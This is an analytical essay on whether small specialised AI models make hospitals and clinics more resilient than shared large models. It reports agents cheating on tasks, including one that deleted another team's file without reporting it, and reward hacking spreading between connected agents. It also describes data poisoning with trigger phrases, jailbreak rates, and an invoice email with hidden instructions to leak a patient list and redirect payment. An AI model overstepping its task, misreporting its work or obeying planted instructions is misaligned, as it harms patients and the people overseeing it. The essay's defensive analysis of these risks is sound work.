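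These rough estimates cover a single successful run. They leave out failed attempts, specialists' salaries, and the work of collecting and cleaning the text, which could easily cost more than the computing. Each hospital would also have to repeat much of the work whenever it wanted a better base model.

Separate data would be harder to get than computing power. Even Lang1 was trained mostly on internet text, and if ten hospitals did the same, their models would learn from much the same pages. The hospitals could divide the text between them, but their models would be somewhat less accurate. Many web pages now also include text written by popular chatbots, so even a newly pretrained model may learn something from the same few teachers.

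A hospital can avoid a shared teacher more easily when it has records with known answers. It could train a coding model on past diagnoses that its own staff have coded, though the model would also learn their mistakes. For some narrow tasks, a hospital may not need a base model either. A simple classifier that sorts referral letters can learn directly from the hospital's own letters, which makes it fairly easy to avoid both a shared base model and a shared teacher.

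For tasks that do need a language model, hospitals could agree to use different existing base models and teachers. If ten hospitals chose base models in the same proportions as developers on Hugging Face, about seven would use Qwen. If they split evenly among five families, a fault in one family would affect only two hospitals.

This would require no new pretraining, but some hospitals might have to accept a weaker model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, which limits the choice for anyone who wants to avoid them. Some shared mistakes would also remain, because even small models from different families make many of the same ones.

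## Whether small specialised models are harder to attack

The third premise is that a small specialised model is less exposed to attack than a general-purpose one, or does less damage when it fails. How much harm attackers can do depends on how easy it is to subvert one model, what that model can reach, and how many models they can try. Specialisation clearly helps limit the damage, but there is little evidence that small models are harder to subvert, and a sector that replaces one model with many gives attackers more targets.

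### How easy it is to subvert one model

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that large general models are inherently more vulnerable to three kinds of attack: extracting private records from a trained model, planting malicious examples in its training data (poisoning), and wording a request so that the model breaks its rules (jailbreaking).

Some researchers blame the number of parameters for large models' tendency to leak private records and their vulnerability to poisoned training data. The leading protection for private records is differential privacy, which adds a little random noise to every parameter during training to obscure the influence of any one record. A model with more parameters needs more noise in total. The main defence against poisoning is to discard training examples that look unusual, which gets harder as the number of parameters grows.

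Forged examples can shift a larger model further without being filtered out. Suppose each honest example nudges a model's *d* parameters, and the nudges vary by about *s* in each parameter. A typical honest example then lies about *s*√*d* from the average. An attacker can forge examples that lie just as far away, all in one harmful direction, and a filter that checks only distance will not catch them. If 1% of the examples are forged, they shift the average in that direction by 0.01*s*√*d*. That is a tenth of *s* for a model with 100 parameters, but ten times *s* for a model with a million.

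El-Mhamdi and colleagues link jailbreaking to the length of the input a model accepts, because a longer input gives an attacker more room to steer the model. They also argue that general models are trained on such varied web pages that malicious ones are hard to pick out. A forged document should stand out more in a specialised model's training data, such as a collection of referral letters.

These are reasons to expect large models to be harder to defend, but they do not show how often attacks succeed. Experiments have been less favourable to small models.

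#### Poisoned training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to compromise a larger model. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

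At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

Smaller models were no harder to poison with a given number of documents than larger ones, at least up to 13 billion parameters. This counts against the argument that having fewer parameters makes a model harder to attack. But larger models train on more text, so an attacker has more chances to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data.

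Who can add to the training data matters more for a hospital. Anyone can publish a web page, but forging a referral letter requires access to the hospital's records. If poisoning a classifier also took about 250 letters, the forgeries would make up a fifth of a collection with 1,000 genuine ones, and somebody would probably notice. These barriers protect a classifier trained only on the hospital's letters, but a fine-tuned Qwen model starts with whatever its base model learned from the web. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a planted behaviour, but slowly.

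#### Jailbreaks

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 small chat models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They gave each model 70 harmful requests, first in plain words and then disguised in various known ways. 61% of the models complied with more than 40% of attempts on average, and 37% complied with more than half of the plain requests.

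Two larger models tested alongside the small ones did not do much better overall. The table compares them with smaller models from the same families.

| Model | Complied with plain requests | Average over all kinds of attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 24% | 50% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 23% | 41% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 20% | 41% |
| StableLM 2 Chat, 1.6 billion | 76% | 68% |
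| StableLM 2 Chat, 12 billion | 19% | 51% |

The larger models were better at refusing plain requests, but much of that advantage disappeared when the requests were disguised. Among the 59 small models, size had almost no correlation with average vulnerability (0.11, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect). Wang and colleagues think training matters more than size.

Among the small models, the larger ones were worse at resisting some of the more elaborate disguises, apparently because they understood the request. Some of the weakest models resisted only because they lost track of what the attacker wanted. When an attack on such a model did succeed, the answer was often repetitive and too vague to be much use. These results give El-Mhamdi and colleagues some support. The ability to follow complicated instructions does seem to help attackers, although a hospital would usually want a model that has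 it.

*Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models of under 4 billion parameters with three of 7 to 8 billion. Most of the small ones were easier to jailbreak, and among the small models, the larger ones were slightly safer. Wang and colleagues tested far more small models, so their finding that size hardly matters is probably more reliable.

Yi and colleagues also tested using a separate model to filter out harmful requests before they reached four small models. Attacks that had worked 20% to 80% of the time now worked at most 2% of the time. This probably overstates how well the filter works, because the researchers used the same model to judge whether an attack had succeeded. If it failed to recognise something as harmful, it could both let the request through and mark the attack as a failure. The filter also had 8 billion parameters, at least twice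 as many as any model it protected, so it would be hard to fit on a device that can barely hold the small model.

All these tests used general chat models without access to tools. A hospital should care whether odd wording in a record can make its tumour-coding model assign the wrong code, which the tests did not measure. Whether the model can be made to give advice on fraud matters little as long as only staff use it and the software around it accepts only codes. The tests are good evidence against the idea that small size makes a model robust, but poor evidence about specialised models.

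#### Cheating without an attacker

A model can also overstep its instructions when nobody is attacking it. The security company Gray Swan gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

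Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and between 16.6% and 44.1% for the four open-weight models. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

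Every model named here is general-purpose, so these figures don't show that small specialised models are more likely to cheat. A cheaper general agent can still choose how it does a task, which makes cheating possible. Sol's low rate also shows that a cheaper model need not cheat more. AISI found cheating in all its capability tests (AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). According to the news site CyberScoop, it saw no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat. The researchers suspected training methods instead.

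A classifier that can only return one of four labels has almost no way to cheat.

### How much damage a subverted model can do

The better security argument for specialisation assumes that some attacks will succeed. Engineers limit the consequences by dividing a system into modules, each with a defined job, and giving each module only the access its job requires. This rule about access, called least privilege, is decades older than language models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply it to AI, saying that a model that is only answering requests should typically have access to its input and the hardware it runs on, but not to the internet, files, webcam or keyboard.

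#### One email, two offices

Suppose a clinic has an AI assistant that can read and send email, open files and pay bills. The assistant receives a message that looks like a supplier's invoice but contains a hidden instruction to send the clinic's patient list to an outside address and pay the invoice into a new bank account.

An AI assistant may follow instructions in an email as if they came from its user, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. The security organisation OWASP still ranks it as the most dangerous threat to language models, although there have been few incidents so far (Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

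Microsoft 365 Copilot is a real assistant similar to the clinic's, with access to customers' email and documents. A flaw called EchoLeak would have let an attacker extract data from it without the user clicking on anything. Models have since become better at ignoring planted instructions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of such attacks in its tests, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). At that rate, an attacker who sent 35 emails as good as those in the test would expect about one to work.

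Suppose the clinic instead uses three narrow models. One reads and sorts incoming email, another finds files when staff ask, and a third prepares payments. The same message reaches the mail model and may well subvert it. But the mail model cannot open the patient list or pay anyone. The worst it can do is misfile that message or later ones.

Whether the separation works depends on what the mail model passes to the payment model. If it passes on only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, the hidden instruction doesn't reach the payment model, and the payment software can look up the supplier's bank account in the clinic's own records. The attacker might still get a false amount through, so somebody should compare it with the order. But if the mail model passes on the full text, the payment model receives the hidden instruction too and may follow it.

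El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that a module with few privileges can still do great harm if other parts of the system trust its output. Their example is a language model that answers email without any check, which an attacker could use to spread a worm from one mailbox to the next. An attacker who cannot reach a privileged module directly may also be able to trick it through another module.

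The clinic could impose the same limits on three copies of one giant model, and should if no small model can read invoices reliably. Small models mainly make each extra copy cheaper. Separating the permissions saves the clinic less work than using one assistant that can check an invoice against the contract and then pay it, because a person has to connect the three models.

#### When separate permissions outweigh weaker models

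Separate models can each be easier to subvert than an all-purpose assistant and still leave the patient list safer. Suppose attackers subvert the assistant in 2% of years (an invented figure). They can then steal the list, because the assistant can both open files and send email. In the office with separate models, where one opens files and another reads and replies to email, attackers would have to subvert both to steal the list.

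If attackers subvert each narrow model in 6% of years, independently of the other, they subvert both in 0.36% of years. The list is then over five times safer than with a single model subverted in 2% of years, although each narrow model is three times as easy to subvert. The clinic would be worse off only if each narrow model were subverted in more than 14% of years (the square root of 2%).

The same office has more small breaches with three models. At least one model is breached in 17% of years, and an attacker who only wants to read the email succeeds three times as often as before.

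Independence between models matters as much for attacks as for ordinary errors. If a third of successful attacks worked on both the mail and file models, attackers would compromise both in about 2.2% of years, and the clinic would have gained nothing by separating them. Attacks that work on both are more likely when the models share a base model.

#### Escaping human control

Some researchers worry about AI agents that pursue goals of their own and resist being switched off or corrected. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests several ways to reduce this risk, including narrowing an agent's knowledge to one field, limiting its actions and letting it plan only a short way ahead. Someone who accepts this might say that a system that knows only about tumours could not escape human control, because it would not know enough about computers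 or people to plan how.

The argument that a specialised model is safer because it lacks general knowledge seems right for a classifier trained only on referral letters, but it is much less convincing for a fine-tuned language model. A Qwen model fine-tuned to code tumours was first trained on a large part of the web, including a great deal about computers and people, and fine-tuning does not reliably remove that knowledge. The model's limited access is better protection than its supposed lack of general knowledge.

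Specialised systems working together can also act as one general agent, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out. One might write code, another might persuade people and a third might plan. None could do much alone, but the group could have all the abilities that make a general agent worrying. A company that wanted to automate a whole job would have good commercial reasons to connect them.

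There is some evidence that behaviour spreads between connected agents, although it comes from general models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

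Vaid's agents could read one another's work and copy it. Three office models that exchange only invoice numbers and amounts could not spread a habit in this way. Carlsmith's objection therefore applies fully to specialised agents that communicate freely, but hardly at all to classifiers with fixed outputs. Because the risk depends on what the models can exchange, a regulator could not judge it by inspecting each model separately.

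### How many targets a whole fleet offers

Security specialists debated software diversity long before anyone proposed it for language models. In September 2003, a month after the Blaster worm spread through Windows computers, Dan Geer and six colleagues published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, a report on the dominance of Microsoft Windows. They argued that when nearly every computer runs the same operating system, one flaw can expose nearly all of them. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry.

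Critics replied that an organisation with several operating systems has several sets of flaws to find and patch. If an attacker needs only one way in, each additional system offers another chance. They also argued that a single product with a large security budget might be safer than many neglected ones. In early 2002, Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for weeks so that its programmers could look for security flaws, which few smaller companies could have afforded.

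The two sides were partly talking about different attackers. If ten hospitals run ten different systems, an attacker who wants to get into any one of them benefits, because they can choose the weakest, but an attacker who wants to shut down all ten has to find ten ways in. Geer and colleagues worried mainly about the second kind of attack, where their argument is strongest.

#### Geer's argument applied to AI

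The case against relying on one supplier remains strong. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud email, in which hackers used a stolen signing key to read mail at 22 organisations that all depended on it. Ten hospitals running models on their own machines would not share such a key.

Small specialised models may still share a base model, and attacks prepared on a public base model often work on models derived from it. A limit like the one Geer and colleagues proposed would therefore have to apply to base models, so that ten brands of coding model built on Qwen would count as one model.

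Diversity also protects less when new attacks are cheap. In 2003, an attacker who wanted to break into a different system usually had to find a flaw in it by hand. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that in a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software.

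Attackers now have stronger tools. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards against such use switched off, broke into a test network on their own. The network had been through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. If a model can break into each of ten different hospitals' networks, attacking all ten still costs ten times as much as attacking one, but the total may be too small to deter anyone.

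Defenders can use the same tools. The systems in DARPA's contest produced acceptable repairs for 68% of the planted flaws they found, and repaired 11 of the 18 new ones. A small team can now look for flaws that once took a specialist to find, though it still has to install the repairs on every system it runs.

#### Whether small teams can match a large laboratory

A small team almost certainly cannot make an open-ended chatbot hard to attack. Gray Swan has run 19 public contests in which people try to break AI models, with 8.5 million conversations and over $1 million in prizes. In the latest, in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, ten attempts would break Terra about 3% of the time and the Nvidia model about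 70% of the time. Nvidia has far more money than a small team, so its result shows that money alone does not secure a model.

Even the best result is less reassuring for a product with millions of users. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A successful technique might then work for every customer, although the supplier can usually block it for all of them.

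Tests of small models support the same conclusion. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the more robust group consisted mostly of models from large companies, such as Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3. Attacks on this group succeeded less than 40% of the time on average. Attacks on the less robust group, which included several models from academic projects and smaller companies, succeeded more than 50% of the time. One exception was MiniCPM, which was in the more robust group but came from a much smaller developer. The comparison is rough because some of the weaker models were also older, but it suggests that a hospital could benefit from some of a large company's safety work by downloading that company's small model. The hospital would then share the model's flaws with everyone else who downloaded it.

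Small teams also have to secure the ordinary software around a model, and many now write it with AI. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models, which found security flaws in at least 62% of them. The nine models made broadly the same mistakes. If ten hospitals each wrote their own payment software with such tools, all ten programs might have the same security flaw.

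A specialised system needs less security work than a chatbot. Nobody can check in advance everything a chatbot might be made to write, but a few lines of code can ensure that a letter classifier returns only one of its four labels. The classifier can still return a wrong label, but the team can test for this with old letters, which three people might do well.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a similar point with SHA-256, a standard function that computes a short fingerprint of any file. It does one job, so experts have been able to study it closely for decades, and most modern software relies on it. This is a good argument for specialisation, but it complicates the case for diversity. People trust SHA-256 because everyone uses the same function, and a serious flaw in it would affect nearly everyone at once.

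Ten hospitals could pay one good team to write software that checks their models' inputs and outputs, while each hospital kept a different model. This would probably be safer than ten poorly maintained versions of the software, but a bad update could stop all ten hospitals' models at once.

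## What small specialised models can and cannot do

A small model can replace a general-purpose one only if it does the job about as well. On narrow tasks with plenty of training examples, small models often match or beat large ones. They fall far behind on long tasks in which each step depends on the result of the last. A hospital, for example, can work around this by passing difficult cases to a large model, but it then still depends on that model's supplier for those cases.

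### The argument from narrow tasks

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues argue that an AI agent uses only a small part of what its language model can do. The software around the model repeatedly sends it the same few kinds of request, such as to classify a message or fill in another program's settings. The reply must follow a strict format because a program will read it. A small model fine-tuned on one task in one format should therefore be enough.

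Some small models have matched or beaten larger ones on particular tests. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched models with 30 billion on tests of common sense and programming. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at using software tools. These results date from 2025 or earlier, and many came from the small models' own developers. The large models used for comparison are now long out of date.

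Belcak and colleagues also estimated how many of the requests in three open-source agents could go to small models. They put the share at 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates programs through the screen. These figures are judgements that they did not test by replacing any of the models. In each case they expected small models to have trouble with planning or unexpected errors.

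The main objection addressed in "Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" is that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. The paper replies that the studies behind this claim compare models of one design, whereas small models can use designs that suit their size. A developer can also fine-tune a small model for the task, or let it reason for longer because each step takes little compute. Finally, the paper argues that agents break complicated problems into steps so simple that broad understanding adds little. This last reply is the least convincing, because someone has to choose the steps, and errors build up over a long series of them.

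### Small and large models on the same tasks

Relation extraction means finding how the people, places and organisations in a text are connected, for example that a person was born in a particular town. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters for this task. It averaged 0.83 out of 1 on general texts such as news and Wikipedia articles, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66.

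The two large models had only brief instructions and no worked examples, so they lacked information on how the people who labelled the tests treated borderline cases. RoBERTa, the older type of model that did well at finding patients' details in Lausanne, also beat both of them after training on the task, so the training seems to have mattered more than the kind of model.

*OraclePhys* (2026) made a somewhat fairer comparison on a structural engineering problem, where the task was to identify the storey that governs how a building responds to a load. Given 32 worked examples, Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well as a simple formula. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 4,000 structures scored 0.30 higher.

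Fine-tuning matters most for the smallest models. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), fine-tuning raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy at sorting bank customers' requests from 22.2% to 60.5%, while models with 4 billion parameters gained only 5 to 8 percentage points. Scores on general-knowledge questions hardly changed at either size. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) found that fine-tuning made about ten times as much difference as model size in predicting people's choices in psychology experiments.

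#### A task that small models do badly

Programmers use a terminal, a window for typed commands, to install software, repair code and run servers. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 such tasks, the best frontier systems succeed 87.4% of the time and the strongest small models 28.8%.

Specialised training closes only part of the gap between small and large models. In its developers' own tests, Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained for terminal work, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, compared with 21.6% for the base model and 62.3% for GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model.

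Tmax-9B solved 61.8% of tasks at least once in 32 attempts. Repeated attempts help only if something can identify one that worked. Suvarna and colleagues had GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B choose from the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task. At least one attempt succeeded on 56.2% of tasks. GLM-5.2 picked a successful attempt on 44.0% of tasks and Tmax-9B on 37.2%.

#### Five jobs inside one agent

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested the proposal of Belcak and colleagues on a working home-automation system. The system's agent uses a language model for five jobs. The study ran nine models on 280 cases without fine-tuning any of them. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

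| Job | Gemma 4 E4B (small) | Gemma 4 26B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the kind of request | 91.7 | 91.7 | 94.4 |
| Classify requests about managing the system | 96.4 | 96.4 | 92.9 |
| Choose which devices to switch | 81.9 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| Plan an automation | 50.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| Write the code for it | 80.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

The difference between Gemma 4 26B and Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically clear only in writing code. However, the samples were small, and Sonnet did better in all five cases where the two differed in choosing devices. At 26 billion parameters, this Gemma model is also too large to count as "small" under most definitions. The smaller Gemma did just as well at the two classification tasks but was far worse at planning.

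*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the same 26-billion-parameter Gemma model with GPT-5, a frontier model from 2025. Gemma passed 60.0% of runs overall and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. Both almost always succeeded when a task needed a single tool. On long plans with several constraints, Gemma never succeeded and GPT-5 succeeded 10% of the time.

Together, these results support the premise for hospital tasks such as sorting letters, which have fixed answers and past examples to learn from. They support it much less for agents that have to plan.

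### Learning tasks together or separately

These results seem to conflict with scaling laws, the regular patterns in which language models make fewer errors as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Scaling laws have encouraged developers to train one model on everything. El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specialisation, but they acknowledge that this approach has some theoretical support from Stein's paradox, a result in statistics.

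Suppose ten hospitals each use only their own records to estimate what percentage of their referred patients have gout. Stein's paradox is that when there are three or more quantities to estimate, some way of combining the data always has a lower expected total squared error than estimating each one separately, even if the quantities are unrelated.

One version, for four or more hospitals, moves each estimate towards the average:

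new estimate = average + (1 − (*k* − 3)*s*²/*S*) × (own estimate − average)

Here *k* is the number of hospitals, *s*² is the variance of the random error in each estimate, and *S* is the sum of the squared distances between the estimates and their average. With ten hospitals, an *s* of 1 percentage point and an *S* of 14, the multiplier is 1 − 7/14, or one half. A hospital that found 5% when the average was 3% would use 4%.

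The method works because an unusually high estimate is often partly luck. But the guarantee covers only the total error across the ten hospitals. A hospital whose patients really have more gout than usual may get a worse estimate. With pooling, a mistake in one hospital's records also affects every other hospital's estimate.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the statistical argument leaves out the cost of computing, which may be much higher for a general model. They add that it assumes all the data are safe to learn from, when pooled data may contain private records or examples that an attacker has planted. They give the example of recommendation systems, which learn about each user from similar users, so people can manipulate them with fake accounts.

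*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that specialists also perform better. A developer with limited resources can usually achieve more on a task by working only on that task than by dividing the same effort among many. If tasks need conflicting changes to the same parameters, training a model on several of them can even make it worse at each, an effect called negative transfer. The paper's main example is AlphaFold, which predicted protein shapes far better than earlier systems because its developers designed and trained it only for that.

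They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, but it adds little to their case. The theorem states that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Real tasks share much structure, such as grammar, so we cannot infer from it whether a general model will be worse at coding tumours. AlphaFold is better evidence for specialisation, but Google DeepMind built it, so it does not show what a hospital's own team could do.

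Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large general models send each input to a few specialised groups of parameters. They read this design as an admission by developers that specialisation works. If they are right, a large supplier can get many of the benefits of specialisation within one model, but its customers would still all depend on that model.

The experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. The fine-tuned Qwen model that beat GPT-5.4 first learned language from a broad mixture of text and then learned one task. Training models this way works well, but it can also leave ten hospitals relying on the same base model.

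### Why small models keep improving

A small model released today can do things that small models could not do two years ago. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of ability and difficulty. It estimated that, because of better algorithms, training a model to a given level takes about a sixth as much computing each year as it did the year before. Developers can therefore train a better model of the same size with the same budget.

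The gain for small models may be lower than this. An earlier estimate held that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for less than a 100-fold gain for models trained with little computing, because the most important advances helped mainly at large scale. However, their experimental models had at most 29 million parameters, far fewer than even the smallest chat models today.

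Developers can also improve a small model by distilling a larger one into it or by training it for much longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much computing to train a model can reduce the computing needed to run it about tenfold. Both methods favour large developers, which own the best models to distil from and can afford the longest training. Hospitals may therefore get better small models each year while still depending on a few companies to produce them.

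In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models running on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the true lag might be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests.

The frontier moves as well. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, it advanced by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Whether such a gap matters depends on the task. They model the score of a model with ability *C* on a test of difficulty *D* as

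1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where α measures how sharply scores rise with ability. Suppose α is 4 and a small model is a year behind the frontier. On a task as difficult as the frontier model is able, the frontier model scores 50% and the small one 10%. On a task 1.5 units easier, they score 99.8% and 97.8%.

Sorting referral letters does not get harder when an AI laboratory releases a better model, so a small model that is good enough this year should still be good enough next year, provided the letters do not change much. Defending a hospital's network does get harder, because attackers can use the new model too.

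### Three limits

#### Unfamiliar inputs

A model fine-tuned for one task may do badly when its inputs change. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a model that assigns documents to 51 categories. The model beat frontier models by 15 to 20 percentage points on the main test, but by only 7.4 points on real documents from an outside source.

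A change to a task may affect every user at once. In early 2020, the World Health Organization introduced a new diagnosis code for COVID-19. A medical coding model trained in 2019 could not have assigned that code, and ten hospitals with independently built models would all have needed to retrain them in the same weeks.

A model is more dangerous when it does not recognise that a request is outside its job. Kasnesis and colleagues tested models with requests for devices that the building did not have, such as a television in an office without one. Gemma 4 E2B, one of the small models, tried to operate some other device for 87.2% of these requests. The smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, never did this, but only because it took no action on any request, even valid ones.

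Better design can reduce the problem. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) built agents for biomedical research that answer a series of multiple-choice questions about which tool to use and which values to enter. One option is always to use no tool. These agents declined 87% to 94.5% of requests that none of their tools could handle. Ordinary agents built on local language models declined 41% to 97%, and two of the most cautious also failed to act on at least a quarter of valid requests.

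#### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

To build a specialised model, someone has to define its task. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that this is extremely hard for some common tasks, including drafting emails and translating. For example, a hospital can list the codes for tumours but not everything that makes a good reply to a worried patient.

Other tasks have a clear goal but no fixed series of steps. Suppose an insurer rejects a hospital's bills and a manager wants to know why. The cause might be a wrong code, an expired contract or a software update. The result of the first check determines what to check next, so the hospital cannot decide beforehand which narrow models it will need.

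*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's depth as the number of turns that must happen in order because a model needs the results of one turn to choose its commands for the next. Many tests that look long are shallow by this measure. Of the automatically generated terminal tasks that models could solve, 94% took no more than three turns. Huang and colleagues then built 105 deeper tasks and tested six models on them, including general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model passed fewer than half, so deep tasks are hard for large models too.

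#### Chains of models

When a hospital divides a job among several models, each works on the output of the one before. If each of ten steps succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). To raise that to 98%, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

Small differences in the reliability of each step therefore become large ones over the chain. If each of the ten steps succeeded 95% of the time instead of 98%, the chain would succeed only 60% of the time.

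Errors that look like normal output are especially harmful in a chain. Tzanis and Klontzas found that ordinary local agents put at least one invented value into 5.5% to 19.7% of their requests to software tools. At the lowest of these rates, 43% of chains with ten requests would contain an invented value. The multiple-choice agents invented none in 10,888 requests because they could only pick from values they had been given, though they could still pick the wrong one. The best multiple-choice agent chose the right tool, or correctly declined, 97.0% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the best ordinary local agent. The comparison did not include a frontier model.

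The 82% figure assumes that failures are independent and never corrected. If all ten models failed on the same 2% of cases, the chain would succeed 98% of the time. Correlated failures therefore make a chain inside one hospital more reliable, although they are bad for a group of hospitals. If failures are independent, checks that catch and correct half the errors at each step raise the chain's success rate from 82% to 90%.

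Goldfeder and colleagues make the same calculation about large language models, which produce their answers one token at a time. But a capable model can sometimes detect a mistake and revise its answer, which a chain of narrow models usually cannot do unless someone has built in a check.

### Sending hard cases to a large model

Belcak and colleagues recommend mixed systems that use small models by default and a large one when a task needs broader ability. A component called a router directs each request to one of the models.

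The simplest router follows a fixed rule for each type of job. Kasnesis and colleagues tried this in a live home, renting a frontier model only for planning and code-writing and running the other jobs on local models. After they excluded three cases affected by problems in the surrounding software, this setup succeeded in 39 of 43 cases. Renting the frontier model for every job also succeeded in 39, at more than three times the cost, and running everything locally succeeded in 35. A fixed rule needs no extra model to choose where each request goes, but it cannot identify an unusually hard request within an easy type of job.

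The stronger model in a mixed system does not have to be very large. *Dr. MAS* (2026) tested a search system in which a 7-billion-parameter model checked the work of two 3-billion-parameter models. This system did almost as well as one with three 7-billion-parameter models.

Another kind of router assesses each request separately. The cheapest way to do this is to have the small model predict whether it will succeed, but small models predict this poorly. Suvarna and colleagues had models estimate their chance of success before starting each terminal task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates were 41 percentage points too high on average, compared with 15 for GLM-5.2. On one task it estimated an 88% chance of success and then failed all 32 attempts. A router using that estimate would have sent the task to the small model instead of the model that could do it.

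#### What the fallback brings back

The coding model in the earlier example gets 3% of diagnoses wrong. It is wrong on 41% of the hard ones, which make up 5% of the total, and 1% of the rest. If a router sends every hard diagnosis to a large model that gets 10% of them wrong, the overall error rate falls to 1.45%. If the router recognises only half the hard diagnoses, the rate is 2.2%.

With the perfect router, about a third of the remaining errors come from the large model. If ten hospitals use the same large model, they share its errors on hard diagnoses, however different their small models are. They also all lose access to it in an outage. Each hospital's small model can still code 95% of its diagnoses, but staff must code the rest by hand or accept the small model's answers, which are wrong for 41% of them.

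The hospital now sends far fewer requests to the supplier, but the harm from losing the supplier has fallen much less. The hard cases, which it still sends there, may be the ones where a mistake matters most.

A crisis could also send everyone to the fallback at once. Suppose a thousand hospitals normally pass 5% of their diagnoses to the fallback, and its supplier has reserved enough computing power for twice that. A new disease that the small models weren't trained on then raises the share to 40%. Demand rises eightfold at every hospital in the same weeks, and the reserved capacity covers only a quarter of it. The supplier could move capacity from other customers, unless the crisis had made their small models unreliable too.

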